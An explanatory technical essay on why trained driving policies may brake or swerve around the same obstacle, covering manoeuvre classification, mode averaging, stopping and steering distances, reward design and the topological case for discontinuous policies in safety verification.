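# Multimodal behaviour in learned driving policies: why a trained car may brake or swerve, and what that means for verification

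## What it means for a driving policy to have several manoeuvres

A driving policy is a function that takes what a car observes and returns steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers can write this function by hand or train a neural network to perform it. In training, the network drives in a simulator, a program scores the driving, and an algorithm adjusts the network until the scores stop improving. Nobody specifies how a trained car should respond to any particular hazard. It may brake for an obstacle, or steer round it to the left or right, and its manoeuvre can depend on a few centimetres of position, a random draw, or the training run that produced the network. Anyone proving or testing that the car is safe needs to know what varies and when.

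We use one example throughout: a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) along a straight road, and a stationary obstacle blocks its lane, with free road on both sides. The car can stop, pass on the left or pass on the right. We assume for now that it has enough distance to do any of these, and return later to how much distance each one takes.

The state is the car's position, speed and heading, plus the obstacle's position. A real car observes the state only through sensors, which have some error. An action is one setting of steering and acceleration, and the policy returns a new one many times a second. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states. The reward is a number that the designer's formula assigns to each step, such as a small bonus for progress or a large penalty for a collision. *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving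 Scenarios* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues, 2022) defines the value of a state as the expected sum of the rewards still to come, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets the weight of later rewards.

Reinforcement learning raises this sum by trial. The car drives a batch of simulated encounters, at first more or less at random. The algorithm then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more reward followed it than the policy usually earns from that state. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yang and Chen, 2026) summarises proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm in which each update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, within a limit that keeps the new policy close to the one that did the driving. The car then drives another batch with the updated policy.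 The objective contains only the total reward, so if passing left and passing right earn the same, it favours neither side and gives no extra credit to a policy that can do both.

A driving policy is multimodal when it has several distinct ways of dealing with the same situation. In *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about autonomous racing, a car may overtake on the left, overtake on the right, brake behind its opponent or hold its line, all from the same state. Engineers also often use "multimodal" for a system that combines several kinds of sensor, such as cameras and radar. The word can also describe a forecast of what other people will do. For example, Nair, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving with Uncertain, Multi-modal Predictions*, plan a car's path around another driver who may yield or keep speed.

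### A manoeuvre is a class of trajectories

A manoeuvre has to be a set of trajectories, because a car that stops three metres from an obstacle and one that stops four metres from it are both stopping. Defining manoeuvres therefore means deciding where one set ends and the next begins.

Distinct manoeuvres are usually defined as trajectories in different homotopy classes, a concept from topology. Two trajectories with the same start and end belong to the same class if one can be continuously deformed into the other without touching an obstacle. A pass on the left can be deformed into a wider pass on the left, but not into a pass on the right, because the path would have to run through the obstacle. *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this definition to ships and gives 2^M classes for M obstacles, since a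 ship can pass each obstacle on either side.

That count leaves out stopping, because the definition applies only to trajectories with the same end point, and a car that stops behind the obstacle ends up somewhere different from one that passes it. Chen, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, include stopping by using what they call free-end homotopy. A person standing on the obstacle and turning to keep the car in view would make about half a turn clockwise if the car goes left around the obstacle, about half a turn anticlockwise if it goes right, and hardly turn if it stops short. Chen and colleagues add up this angle along the trajectory and compare it with a threshold to get three classes per obstacle, which they found sufficient for typical driving. They also prove that any two trajectories with the same class for every obstacle can be deformed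 into each other without leaving that class. The method also works for moving obstacles, since it uses only the car's position relative to the obstacle.

Planning engineers have reached much the same list. *Spatiotemporal Motion Planning with Combinatorial Reasoning for Autonomous Driving* (Esterle, Hart and colleagues, 2022) allows three decisions for an obstacle along the car's own path: stay behind, go right or go left. For an obstacle that crosses the path, such as a pedestrian, it adds a fourth, which is to go through before the obstacle arrives. The paper also cites Söntges and Althoff's objection that strict homotopy doesn't group driving trajectories usefully, and it adds the order in which the car passes several obstacles to its own description of a manoeuvre.

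By the turning-angle test, gentle and hard braking are one manoeuvre. There is a good reason to accept this: if gentle braking stops the car in time, so does any harder braking, and a policy could move from one to the other without passing through anything dangerous. The difference may matter a great deal, though, when another car is following close behind. Lecerf and colleagues use a looser criterion that can capture it. They count two behaviours as different when the distance between their typical trajectories exceeds a threshold d, but admit that the choice of d is subjective and that experts may disagree. It seems best to treat braking as one manoeuvre that comes in degrees, and to split it only where a particular safety question requires it.

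Braking while swerving is harder to classify, because the two words describe actions, while a manoeuvre is defined by where the car goes. A car that brakes and steers left has passed on the left if it gets past the obstacle, and has stopped if it halts short of it. The pedals and steering wheel may move almost identically in both cases for the first half second. A car that comes to rest beside the obstacle is a borderline case. The person on the obstacle has made a quarter turn to follow the car, and whether this counts as a stop or a pass depends on where the threshold lies.

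### Four situations that look alike

A report that a trained car "sometimes goes left and sometimes goes right" round an obstacle could describe four different situations. They can be told apart by checking what the car does from the same starting state with new random draws, after a slight displacement, and after retraining with a new seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a training run).

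| What the policy or the training does | Exact repetition | Start a few centimetres to one side | Retraining with a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy with several peaks in one state | Left on some runs, right on others | Much the same proportions | Proportions may change, or a peak may vanish |
| Deterministic policy with a switching boundary | Same manoeuvre every time | Same manoeuvre, unless the shift crosses the boundary | The boundary may lie elsewhere |
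| Training runs that settle on different manoeuvres | Same manoeuvre every time | Same manoeuvre | Possibly the other manoeuvre, everywhere |
| Policy that switches during one encounter | Same wavering each time if deterministic, different wavering if random | The switch comes earlier, later or not at all | The wavering may appear or disappear |

A stochastic policy draws each action from a probability distribution. *Categorical Policies* (Islam and Huber, 2025) notes that the usual choice is a Gaussian, a bell curve whose single peak favours one action per state. Other designs allow several peaks. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal condition for the human or expert driving that a network learns to copy. In a given state, the expert's possible actions fall into a finite number of sets, with a positive distance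 between any two. In the blocked lane, one set might hold steering angles to the left and another angles to the right.

Separate peaks in the distribution over actions don't guarantee separate manoeuvres. A policy could have one peak at gentle braking and another at hard braking, and the car would stop in every run. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere et al., 2026) makes this point with robot arms, where different joint movements can produce nearly the same hand motion. It therefore measures variety by the states a robot visits, which fits the definition of a manoeuvre as a class of trajectories.

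Developers often remove a policy's randomness after training. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, did so by always taking the mean of the distribution. The policy is then deterministic, giving one action for each state. It can still use different manoeuvres in different regions of the state space, and the states where it changes from one to another form its switching boundary. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simulated almost exactly the blocked-lane example, starting the car 1 cm to one side of the centre line, on the line, and 1 cm to the other side. Their policy outputs a weighted sum of bell curves and always acts on the curve with the largest weight. It switched sides within that range. In a second task, with another car approaching from the left, the policy accelerated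 if its own car started far enough ahead and slowed down if it started further back, again with a jump between the two.

Near the boundary between braking and swerving, a deterministic policy can look random on a test track, because no test driver can place a car to the centimetre and sensor readings vary between runs. Testers could check by feeding one recorded observation to the network many times, since a deterministic network returns the same action each time.

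When training runs settle on different manoeuvres, each car shows only one of them. One network always passes left, and another, trained with the same reward but a different seed, always passes right. A tester with one car would never see this variety, which comes from the training method and appears when the manufacturer retrains the network for a software update. The manoeuvres need not be equally good for this to happen. Lecerf and colleagues studied a car that turns left across oncoming traffic, where all the cars start at 20 m/s. It can speed up and cross ahead of the first oncoming car, which earns more reward, or slow down and cross between two of them. They deliberately produced the slower solution by penalising a second policy for resembling the first, so their experiment is little evidence of how often a new seed alone would produce it. It does show that two quite different policies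 can both work for the same driving task in the same road situation.

In the last situation, the car switches manoeuvre mid-encounter, starting to go left and then going right. This can be sensible, as when a pedestrian steps out on the left, but it is worrying when nothing relevant has changed. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes how such switches arise in planners that learn from recorded driving. Such a planner may propose 18 candidate trajectories for each camera frame and follow the one that scores highest. When two candidates score nearly the same, a small change in the image can reverse their order, and the car's direction shifts or oscillates. The paper's remedy is to pick the candidate closest to the previous plan, then refine it using earlier plans. On 17 recorded scenes with turns, the gap between successive six-second plans shrank by 0.97 m, about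 a third, and the collision rate fell by 26% compared with an earlier planner. The set is small, and because the system was also trained to cope with noisy perception, the figures don't isolate the effect of sticking to a plan.

Random policies can have the same problem for a different reason. Longhini and colleagues note that the random input changes at every time step, whereas a manoeuvre takes shape over a whole trajectory. For example, a policy might draw left or right with equal probability ten times a second. At 20 m/s it would draw once every two metres, and if the draws were independent, the chance that the first five agreed would be 1 in 16. In practice, the first movement to the left changes the state, which may make left more likely at the next draw, but this is not guaranteed. One countermeasure is to draw a whole sequence of actions at once, as the robot controller in *Diffusion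 Policy* (2023) does.

### Mode averaging

A car that alternates quickly enough between steering left and right goes straight into the obstacle. Mode averaging, in which a policy returns an action halfway between two good ones, can have the same result without any alternation.

Suppose a network learns by copying recorded drivers, half of whom steered 2 degrees left around an obstacle and half 2 degrees right, and training minimises the average squared error. If the network answers "2 degrees left", its squared error is 0 on half the examples and 4² = 16 on the other half, which averages 8. If it answers "straight ahead", its squared error is 2² = 4 on every example. Straight ahead therefore has the lower average error, even though no driver chose it and it is the only one of the three answers that hits the obstacle. Datres and colleagues state the general rule that, with squared error or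 a single bell curve, the best fit is the mean of the modes, which usually lies in none of them. Averaging within a manoeuvre does no harm, since halfway between gentle and hard braking is medium braking. It is less clear how often averaging does harm in practice. When Datres and colleagues examined standard simulated robot tasks, they found few states with several separate answers, and plain regression remained competitive on those tasks.

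Reinforcement learning is not entirely immune to this problem, even though a car that learns by trial will try going straight, crash and lose reward. In a toy problem chosen for its symmetry, Liu and colleagues placed an agent between several goals, any of which would do. With a Gaussian policy, the pulls toward opposite goals cancelled out and the agent hardly moved. With a policy that can represent several peaks, it went to one goal or another. From the central starting point, the Gaussian policy earned a reward of −41.80 and the policy with several peaks earned −11.94. The latter also earned more from the two other symmetric starting points.

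The driving experiment of Zou and colleagues shows a related effect across neighbouring states. Their comparison policies were continuous functions of position that learned to steer left from the left side of the road and right from the right side. Because the policies were continuous, their steering had to pass through zero somewhere in between, so the car drove straight at the obstacle from a narrow strip near the centre. The strip was less than a centimetre wide in simulation, and one of these policies had looked safe when evaluated from random starting points. A small mobile robot running a continuous policy at 0.3 m/s avoided its obstacle when it started from either side but hit it from the middle.

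## Why braking and swerving can both be right

The road, the obstacle and the grip of the tyres create the choice between stopping, passing left and passing right before anyone trains a network. For the blocked lane, two formulas show which manoeuvres are physically possible at a given speed and distance.

### How much distance each manoeuvre takes

Suppose the car brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a. It stops after v/a seconds, and since its speed falls evenly to zero, its average speed is v/2. Multiplying the two gives the stopping distance, v²/(2a).

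For steering, suppose the car keeps its forward speed v and accelerates sideways at a constant rate a_y. After t seconds it has moved ½a_y·t² to the side. To clear the obstacle, it has to move sideways by a distance w, which is roughly half the car's width plus half the obstacle's, with a little margin. Setting ½a_y·t² = w gives t = √(2w/a_y). The steering distance is how far the car travels forward in that time, v·√(2w/a_y).

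A car that accelerates sideways at a_y = 5 m/s² takes 0.89 s to move w = 2 m and steer clear, whatever its forward speed. The steering distance therefore grows in proportion to speed, while the stopping distance grows with its square. If the car brakes at a = 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the two distances are equal at v = 2a·√(2w/a_y), or about 14.3 m/s (52 km/h).

| Speed | Stopping distance | Steering distance | Both work | Only one works | Neither works |
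|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 8.9 m | beyond 8.9 m | braking, from 6.25 to 8.9 m | under 6.25 m |
| 14.3 m/s | 12.8 m | 12.8 m | beyond 12.8 m | – | under 12.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 17.9 m | beyond 25 m | steering, from 17.9 to 25 m | under 17.9 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 26.8 m | beyond 56.3 m | steering, from 26.8 to 56.3 m | under 26.8 m |

At 20 m/s, a car that detects the obstacle 40 m away can do any of the three. At 20 m, it can avoid the obstacle only by swerving. At 15 m, it will hit the obstacle whatever it does, but full braking would cut the impact speed to about 12.6 m/s.

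A car on the centre line needs 17.9 m to steer past the obstacle on either side. A car that starts 10 cm to the left has to move 1.9 m sideways to pass on the left and 2.1 m to pass on the right, so it needs 17.4 m and 18.3 m respectively. If the obstacle is 18 m away, this car can pass only on the left, whereas a car on the centre line can still pass on either side.

### What the formulas leave out

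A reaction delay of T seconds adds vT to both distances. At 20 m/s, a half-second delay increases the braking distance from 25 m to 35 m and the swerving distance from 17.9 m to 27.9 m. If braking and steering have the same delay, the speed at which they need equal distance stays the same, though in practice the delays may differ.

The steering formula also covers the manoeuvre only until the car has moved 2 m sideways. At that point the car is still travelling sideways at about 4.5 m/s and pointing some 13 degrees away from the direction of the road. If it then starts to straighten at the same 5 m/s², it drifts another 2 m before it runs parallel to the road again, so it needs 4 m of free space to the side. With only 2 m available, it has to accelerate sideways for the first half of the shift and slow down for the second. This takes a distance of 2v·√(w/a_y), or 25.3 m at 20 m/s, which is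 slightly more than the stopping distance. The speed above which steering needs less distance than braking rises from 14.3 to 20.2 m/s. Much of the advantage of swerving therefore depends on how much room there is beside the obstacle and on nobody else being there.

Braking and steering share the tyres' grip, but a car can still do a good deal of both at once. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard limit, known as the friction circle. The largest sideways force on a tyre is √((μF_z)² − F_x²), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, F_z is the load on the tyre and F_x is the braking or driving force. If the whole car is treated as one tyre with 8 m/s² of grip, braking at 8 m/s² leaves nothing for steering, but braking at 4 m/s² leaves 6.9 m/s².

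A slippery road increases the stopping distance more than the steering distance. If both accelerations halve, the stopping distance at 20 m/s doubles to 50 m, while the steering distance rises only to 25.3 m because it depends on the square root of the grip. This calculation favours swerving on ice or in rain, but a swerve is also most likely to spin the car in those conditions. Jiang and colleagues point out that a path can miss the obstacle and still end in a loss of control.

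### Passing before or after crossing traffic

When the hazard is moving, the car can also choose whether to pass in front of it or behind it. Suppose another vehicle will cross the road 40 m ahead, blocking the lane from 2 s to 3 s from now. At a steady 20 m/s, the car would arrive after 2 s and hit it. To pass in front, the car has to cover about 46 m in those 2 s, because its own length and the width of the other vehicle add some 6 m. This takes an acceleration of 3 m/s². To pass behind, it can cover at most 40 m in 3 s, which takes a deceleration of about 4.4 m/s². Any constant acceleration or deceleration between these two values, including their average, causes a collision.

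Homotopy classes cover this case when time is one of the axes. On a graph with time increasing to the right and the car's distance along the road increasing upwards, the crossing vehicle fills a rectangle 6 m tall and 1 s wide. The car's trajectory is a rising line that goes above the rectangle if the car passes first and below it if the car passes second. One line can't be bent into the other without crossing the rectangle, and any line that touches the rectangle represents a collision, so the two trajectories belong to different classes.

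Slowing down and stopping both run below the rectangle, so they count as the same manoeuvre here. A stationary obstacle's rectangle, however, never ends, so the car can't wait for it to move away and has to stay behind it or go round. At an intersection, drivers can often choose only their timing, as with the left-turning car of Lecerf and colleagues.

### What human drivers do

People also use both manoeuvres, and the geometry of the hazard strongly affects which one they use. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) studied this in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, where an oncoming vehicle suddenly steered towards the driver's lane. All three versions of the scenario had the same time to collision, with 21 or 22 human drives in each. When the vehicle cut across steeply, most drivers escaped by steering towards the opposite lane. When it only partly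 entered their lane, they typically steered towards the shoulder. When it came straight at them, most crashed. Johnson and colleagues attribute these crashes to drivers being too uncertain about where the vehicle would go next to find a clear way out.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that could account for such choices. The work is a collaboration between Delft University of Technology and the self-driving car company Waymo. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its future observations as unsurprising as possible, and the outcomes it prefers count as unsurprising. The simulated driver scores possible plans, deducting points for collisions, small safety margins, lost speed, leaving the lane and harsh use of the controls. It also predicts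 many possible paths for the other vehicle and gives more weight to those that follow traffic rules. It keeps to its current plan until enough evidence has built up against it, and then searches a limited number of new ones. To imitate a foot moving between pedals, the model adds a 0.2 s delay before braking, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

When a vehicle ahead braked hard in one scenario, the simulated driver mostly braked at low speeds and mostly swerved, with or without braking, at high speeds. At 15 m/s, it braked without steering more often when the gap was longer. That speed is close to the 14.3 m/s at which the two formulas give the same result, but this is probably a coincidence, since the vehicle ahead was moving and the simulated driver was weighing lost speed against leaving its lane. Schumann and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested for this pattern in people.

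The simulated driver also reproduced the results from Leeds, including the crashes. It collided in 82.3% of runs when the other vehicle came straight at it, and in 51.6% when it could consider ten times as many plans. The researchers had adjusted the model by hand to fit this scenario and the braking one, which weakens the match as evidence. They then tested the model, unchanged, on a third scenario from a Canadian simulator study, in which a vehicle turned into the driver's lane at an intersection without yielding. Like the human drivers, the simulated driver mostly avoided the other vehicle if that vehicle had been waiting at the stop line, and often crashed if it arrived already moving.

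Braking can remove the option to swerve. One altered version of the model, which replanned constantly instead of waiting for evidence, braked early when the vehicle only partly entered its lane. It stopped while still in the way and could no longer steer clear, because a stationary car can't move sideways. Swerving early is also risky because the oncoming driver may correct the mistake and return to the lane the car has just swerved into.

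In the steep version, many human drivers seem to have avoided the collision mainly by braking, with a steering adjustment at the end, while the model relied more on steering. Schumann and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how much they like each manoeuvre.

### How the reward tips the choice

When several manoeuvres are possible, the one a trained policy prefers depends partly on how the reward counts collisions. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (Porav and Newman, 2019) compares two rewards. The flat reward subtracts 1 for every person involved in a collision. The other subtracts an estimate of how badly each person is hurt. For a pedestrian, this is the risk of death, 1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)), where v is the impact speed in km/h. For someone in a car, it is (Δv/71)⁴, where Δv is the sudden change in the car's speed in miles per hour.

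These two rewards can favour opposite manoeuvres. Suppose the obstacle in the blocked lane is a pedestrian, 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. Full braking can't prevent the collision, but it reduces the impact speed from 72 to 32 km/h, where the formula gives a 1.8% risk of death. Suppose also that a swerve misses the pedestrian nine times out of ten and otherwise hits them at 72 km/h, where the risk is 40%. Under the flat reward, braking scores −1 and swerving scores −0.1 on average, so swerving is better. Under the injury-based reward, braking scores −0.018 and swerving −0.04, so braking is better. Swerving would be better under the injury-based reward only if it hit the pedestrian less than about 4.5% of the time.

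Porav and Newman trained one policy with a flat reward and another with an injury-based reward in a driving simulator, and compared both with braking in a straight line. The policies could brake and steer, and collisions were at most 1.5 s away. At 20 m/s and half a second from impact, the risk of severe injury to pedestrians was 5.4% with straight-line braking, 2.5% with the flat reward and 1.1% with the injury-based reward. At 30 m/s, the flat reward did slightly better than the injury-based one (2.9% against 3.5%).

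At 20 m/s, the policy with the flat reward caused more severe injuries to people in cars than plain braking did when impact was 0.5, 0.75 or 1 s away, while the policy with the injury-based reward caused fewer. The flat reward may have encouraged swerves that sometimes ended in fast collisions with other traffic, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't report how often each policy braked or swerved.

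### Recent policies for emergencies

Researchers can rule out a manoeuvre by limiting what a policy controls. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, simulated three vehicles in a line and let the policy control only the acceleration and braking of the middle one, so it could not swerve. The lead vehicle braked as hard as it could, and the middle vehicle could hit it or be hit from behind. In 10,000 random cases, with speeds of 18 to 22 m/s and gaps of 5 to 10 m, braking the middle vehicle as hard as possible led to a collision 94% of the time. The best constant deceleration reduced this to 85%, and two learned policies, each with that constant deceleration as a fallback, reduced it to 59% and 60%.

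Braking harder isn't always safer, so it makes sense here to split braking into several manoeuvres. The two policies, trained with the same reward but different algorithms, behaved differently in one of the two test cases that the paper examines in detail. One accelerated briefly before braking fully, which kept it further from the vehicle behind. The other slowed down for most of the encounter and kept further from the vehicle in front.

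Jiang and colleagues made the opposite restriction. Their policy only steers, while a separate controller holds the speed. The task is to get round an obstacle on a slippery road. The reward subtracts the squares of the car's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. Squaring removes the difference between left and right, so mirror-image swerves receive the same reward if the obstacle is on the centre line and the road is equally wide on both sides. Jiang and colleagues report that the policy reached its goal more often than the comparison methods, both in simulation and in real-vehicle tests.

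Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their policy steering and a throttle, but no brake. It learned by racing among 15 other cars in simulation. The reward grew with the throttle setting, and a crash carried no penalty beyond ending the run and any further reward. This strongly favours steering around obstacles quickly. The researchers then ran tests on a one-tenth-scale car at 1 m/s, with ten trials for each direction of approach by another car. A policy trained against oncoming traffic avoided 80% of collisions from the right, 70% from the left and 60% head-on. One trained to overtake in the direction of traffic did equally well from the sides but avoided only 30% head-on. A conventional planner avoided 70% from the right, 60% from the left and 10% head-on.

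With ten trials, each collision changes the result by ten percentage points, so only the head-on differences are large enough to suggest much. The test also can't show that swerving was better than braking. A model car that could brake at 8 m/s² would stop from 1 m/s in about 6 cm, which might well have been enough when the other car came from the side.

Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, allowed both braking and steering in a harder situation. A simulated car enters a slippery three-lane road at 70 km/h, and a sideways kick to its rear wheels sends it into a skid. Up to two obstacles lie 30 to 70 m ahead. Lee and Kong chose these distances so that simple braking wouldn't be enough. By the stopping formula, a car travelling straight on that surface would need about 48 m to stop, so a car that wasn't skidding might have been able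 to stop before some of the farther obstacles.

Lee and Kong's policy learned from imperfect human driving as well as from trial and error. It regained control and avoided the obstacles in 81.8% of 500 runs, and in 78.2% when the simulation included a physical steering wheel and motor. Standard reinforcement learning without the human examples succeeded in 19% of runs, and the person who provided the examples in about 15%. They judged 87 of the policy's 91 failures in the first 500 runs to be unavoidable, because an obstacle blocked the direction in which the car was already sliding. With 20% less grip than in training, the policy's success rate fell to 37%.

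Changing the reward had similarly large effects. When Lee and Kong halved the weight on stability, smooth control and staying near the original lane, success fell to 38%. Success also fell, to 65%, when they increased the weight on distance from obstacles by half. They give only one success rate for each setting, so some of the difference may come from chance in the training run.

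## Why a small change in position can require a different manoeuvre

A policy that always takes the shorter way round the obstacle passes on the left from the left half of the lane and on the right from the right half. It can't switch between the two by gradually steering less, because a car in the middle would then drive straight into the obstacle. Zou and colleagues, who ran the blocked-lane simulation described earlier, make this argument mathematically in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that a safe policy sometimes has to be "bifurcated", meaning that its action jumps at a switching boundary.

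### Why neighbouring cars stay together

The argument has five premises:

1. A small change in the car's state or in its action makes only a small difference to how it moves next.
2. A small change in the state makes only a small difference to the action that the policy returns.
3. No car that follows the policy from a permitted starting state ever collides.
4. Every such car is in the goal set, for example the stretch of road beyond the obstacle, at a fixed time T.
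5. Any closed loop drawn inside the goal set can be shrunk to a point without touching the obstacle.

Zou and colleagues state the first two as Lipschitz conditions. A function is Lipschitz continuous if any two of its outputs differ by at most a constant L times the difference between their inputs. Such a function can be steep if L is large, but it cannot jump. Most neural networks satisfy this condition, although L may be very large.

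These two premises imply that the car's position at any later time depends continuously on where it started. Imagine a row of cars, one for every possible starting position across the lane, each driving on its own copy of the road. The row can bend and stretch as the cars move, but it can't tear. If the left end goes left, the right end goes right and every car reaches the road beyond the obstacle, the row must pass over it, so at least one car hits it.

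Chen and colleagues classify manoeuvres by measuring how far a person standing on the obstacle would turn to follow the car, and their test leads to the same result. As long as no car collides, the turning angle varies continuously with the starting position. If every car also ends up beyond the obstacle, the angle is always close to half a turn one way or the other (unless a car circles the obstacle). The angle can't change continuously between these values without taking the values in between, so all the cars must pass on the same side.

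Zou and colleagues prove the result with loops. Their loop follows the path of the car that starts on the left to the goal set, crosses the goal set, returns along the other car's path and crosses the lane to where it began, so it surrounds the obstacle. If the policy drives every point on the loop forward until time T, all the points reach the goal set without a collision, and there the loop can shrink to a point. But a loop around an obstacle can't be shrunk to a point without touching the obstacle, so a policy that sends cars around both sides can't satisfy all the premises.

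### A worse policy, or no safe policy at all

Two theorems follow, with different consequences. The suboptimality theorem applies when the best solution uses both sides of the obstacle. No continuous policy can reproduce that solution, but one that always passes on the left may still be safe. It earns less reward because cars that start on the right take a longer route.

The infeasibility theorem is stronger, because it rules out every safe continuous policy. It needs a sixth premise, that the starting states contain a loop that can't be shrunk to a point. In the simplest case, the starting states surround the obstacle. The premise holds for a delivery robot that may start anywhere around a pillar and has to reach one door. It doesn't hold for a car approaching a blocked lane, because all the car's starting states lie on the same side of the obstacle.

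The paper's abstract obscures this difference by stating that a feasible policy must be bifurcated wherever the obstacle-free space has a hole. The theorems don't support that, and the paper's own illustration includes a continuous policy that avoids the obstacle by always passing it on the same side.

Zou and colleagues also say they were the first to identify the mechanism, which may be true within reinforcement learning, but control engineers have known about the underlying problem for decades. Sontag's 1999 survey, *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates it with a dog that wants to reach a cat on the other side of an obstacle. At some position, the dog has to make a discontinuous choice between left and right. Sontag derives this from a theorem of Milnor's. Under a continuous policy, the set of starting positions from which a system settles at a stable resting point must have the same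 topological shape as ordinary space, and a plane with a rectangle cut out does not have that shape.

The dog can start anywhere around the obstacle, so Sontag's example corresponds to the infeasibility theorem. But the example has no deadline, because the dog only has to approach the cat eventually. The later argument adds a fixed time limit and a result about suboptimal policies, which applies to sets of starting positions that don't surround an obstacle.

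*Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) describes the obstruction as well known and avoids it by switching between a controller that steers towards the goal and another that steers around the obstacle. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2019) use a similar switch in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*. They note that the obstruction also affects methods based on barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system away from unsafe states.

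### When always passing on the left is enough

In the blocked lane, a continuous policy can pass on the left from any starting position in the lane, provided that there is enough free road on that side. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle, the car has two seconds before it reaches the obstacle. Accelerating sideways at 5 m/s², it can move 10 m in that time, far more than it needs.

At 18 m this no longer works. As calculated earlier, a car that starts 10 cm to the left of the centre line can pass only on the left, and by symmetry one that starts 10 cm to the right can pass only on the right. Neither can stop in time. Any continuous policy that covers both starts will therefore hit the obstacle from at least one start between them, even though a policy with a jump could avoid it from all of them. This happens because the car's limited grip has removed the alternatives, not because the starts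 surround the obstacle.

These figures assume the car keeps its speed while it steers. Braking at the same time would give it longer to move aside, so it could pass on either side from a wider range of starting positions. At some distance, though, the two ends of the lane would still have no manoeuvre in common.

### How stopping joins left and right

A car that stops behind the obstacle does not reach the road beyond it, so it violates the premise that every car is in the goal set by time T. The person on the obstacle hardly turns to watch this car, so stopping is an intermediate case between half a turn one way and half a turn the other. As the starting position varies, a continuous policy can therefore change from passing on the left, to stopping, to passing on the right without a collision.

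With 40 m to spare, such a policy could slow the car more the closer it starts to the centre line. Cars well to one side would pass the obstacle at nearly full speed, and those nearer the middle would slow almost to a stop before steering round it. A car exactly on the centre line would stop and stay there. The row of cars would stay unbroken because it would still be stretched out behind the obstacle at time T.

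*Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) cites the result that, in a space with round obstacles, a continuous controller for a mobile robot that doesn't depend on time leaves at least one unwanted resting point per obstacle. This point is a saddle, so the robot approaches it along certain paths but drifts away if it is slightly off them. *Real-Time Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* (2024) gives a controller that always brings the robot either to the goal or to a set of such points that has zero volume. The robot gets past a strongly rounded obstacle but can get stuck at one with a flat side facing it.

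Getting stuck is a failure for a delivery robot, but stopping behind the obstacle is usually a good outcome for a car in an emergency, unless another vehicle is about to hit it from behind. At 20 m/s, the blocked lane therefore makes a jump necessary only when the obstacle is less than 25 m away, too close for the car to stop, and the starts vary too much for swerving to the same side to work from all of them. A reward for fast progress could still make a jump worthwhile at longer distances, as the suboptimality theorem allows.

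### Crossing traffic leaves no such bridge

The case for a jump is stronger when another vehicle crosses the car's path. In the earlier example, a vehicle blocks the road 40 m ahead between 2 s and 3 s from now, and the car must travel 6 m past that point to get clear. Suppose the car can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² and starts anywhere between 20 and 45 m from the crossing point.

A car that starts 45 m away has to pass behind the other vehicle, because passing in front would take an acceleration of 5.5 m/s². It has plenty of room to slow down. A car that starts 20 m away would stop in the other vehicle's path even if it braked fully, so it has to pass in front, which it can do by keeping its speed. From 25 to 40 m, both manoeuvres are possible.

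At 2.5 s after the start, when the other vehicle is in the way, the car that started 20 m away must have cleared the crossing and the one that started 45 m away must still be short of it. Under a continuous policy, the cars that started between them fill the whole stretch between those two positions, so at least one is in the crossing at that moment. This proof uses only the rule that a continuous quantity can't skip values. It doesn't require a goal, a deadline or starting positions that surround anything.

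Stopping before the crossing is just a way of letting the other vehicle go first, so the policy still needs a jump somewhere between 25 and 40 m. Drivers face a similar choice when a traffic light turns amber, and a driver who does something halfway between stopping and going may end up in the middle of the junction.

### How thin the dangerous strip can be

An engineer may object that a continuous policy can be very steep. It will still fail from some starting positions, but perhaps only from a strip so thin that no real car will ever start there.

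To see how far this objection holds, suppose the policy accelerates the car away from the centre line in proportion to its distance from it, up to a maximum of 5 m/s². A steeper policy reaches the maximum at a smaller distance. The car starts parallel to the road at 20 m/s, with perfect sensors and no delay. The table gives the width of the strip of starting positions from which the car fails to get 2 m clear of the centre line in time.

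| Distance from the centre line at which the policy steers fully | Obstacle 40 m away | Obstacle 20 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 9.5 cm | 88 cm |
| 10 cm | 0.05 mm | 6.6 cm |
| 1 cm | effectively zero | 1.4 mm |

At 40 m, making the policy ten times steeper shrinks the strip by a factor of almost 2,000. As the car drifts away from the centre line, the policy steers harder, so the car's distance from the line grows roughly exponentially. At 20 m, the car has much less time for this growth. A policy with a jump at the centre line would save every car at that distance, because steering needs only 17.9 m.

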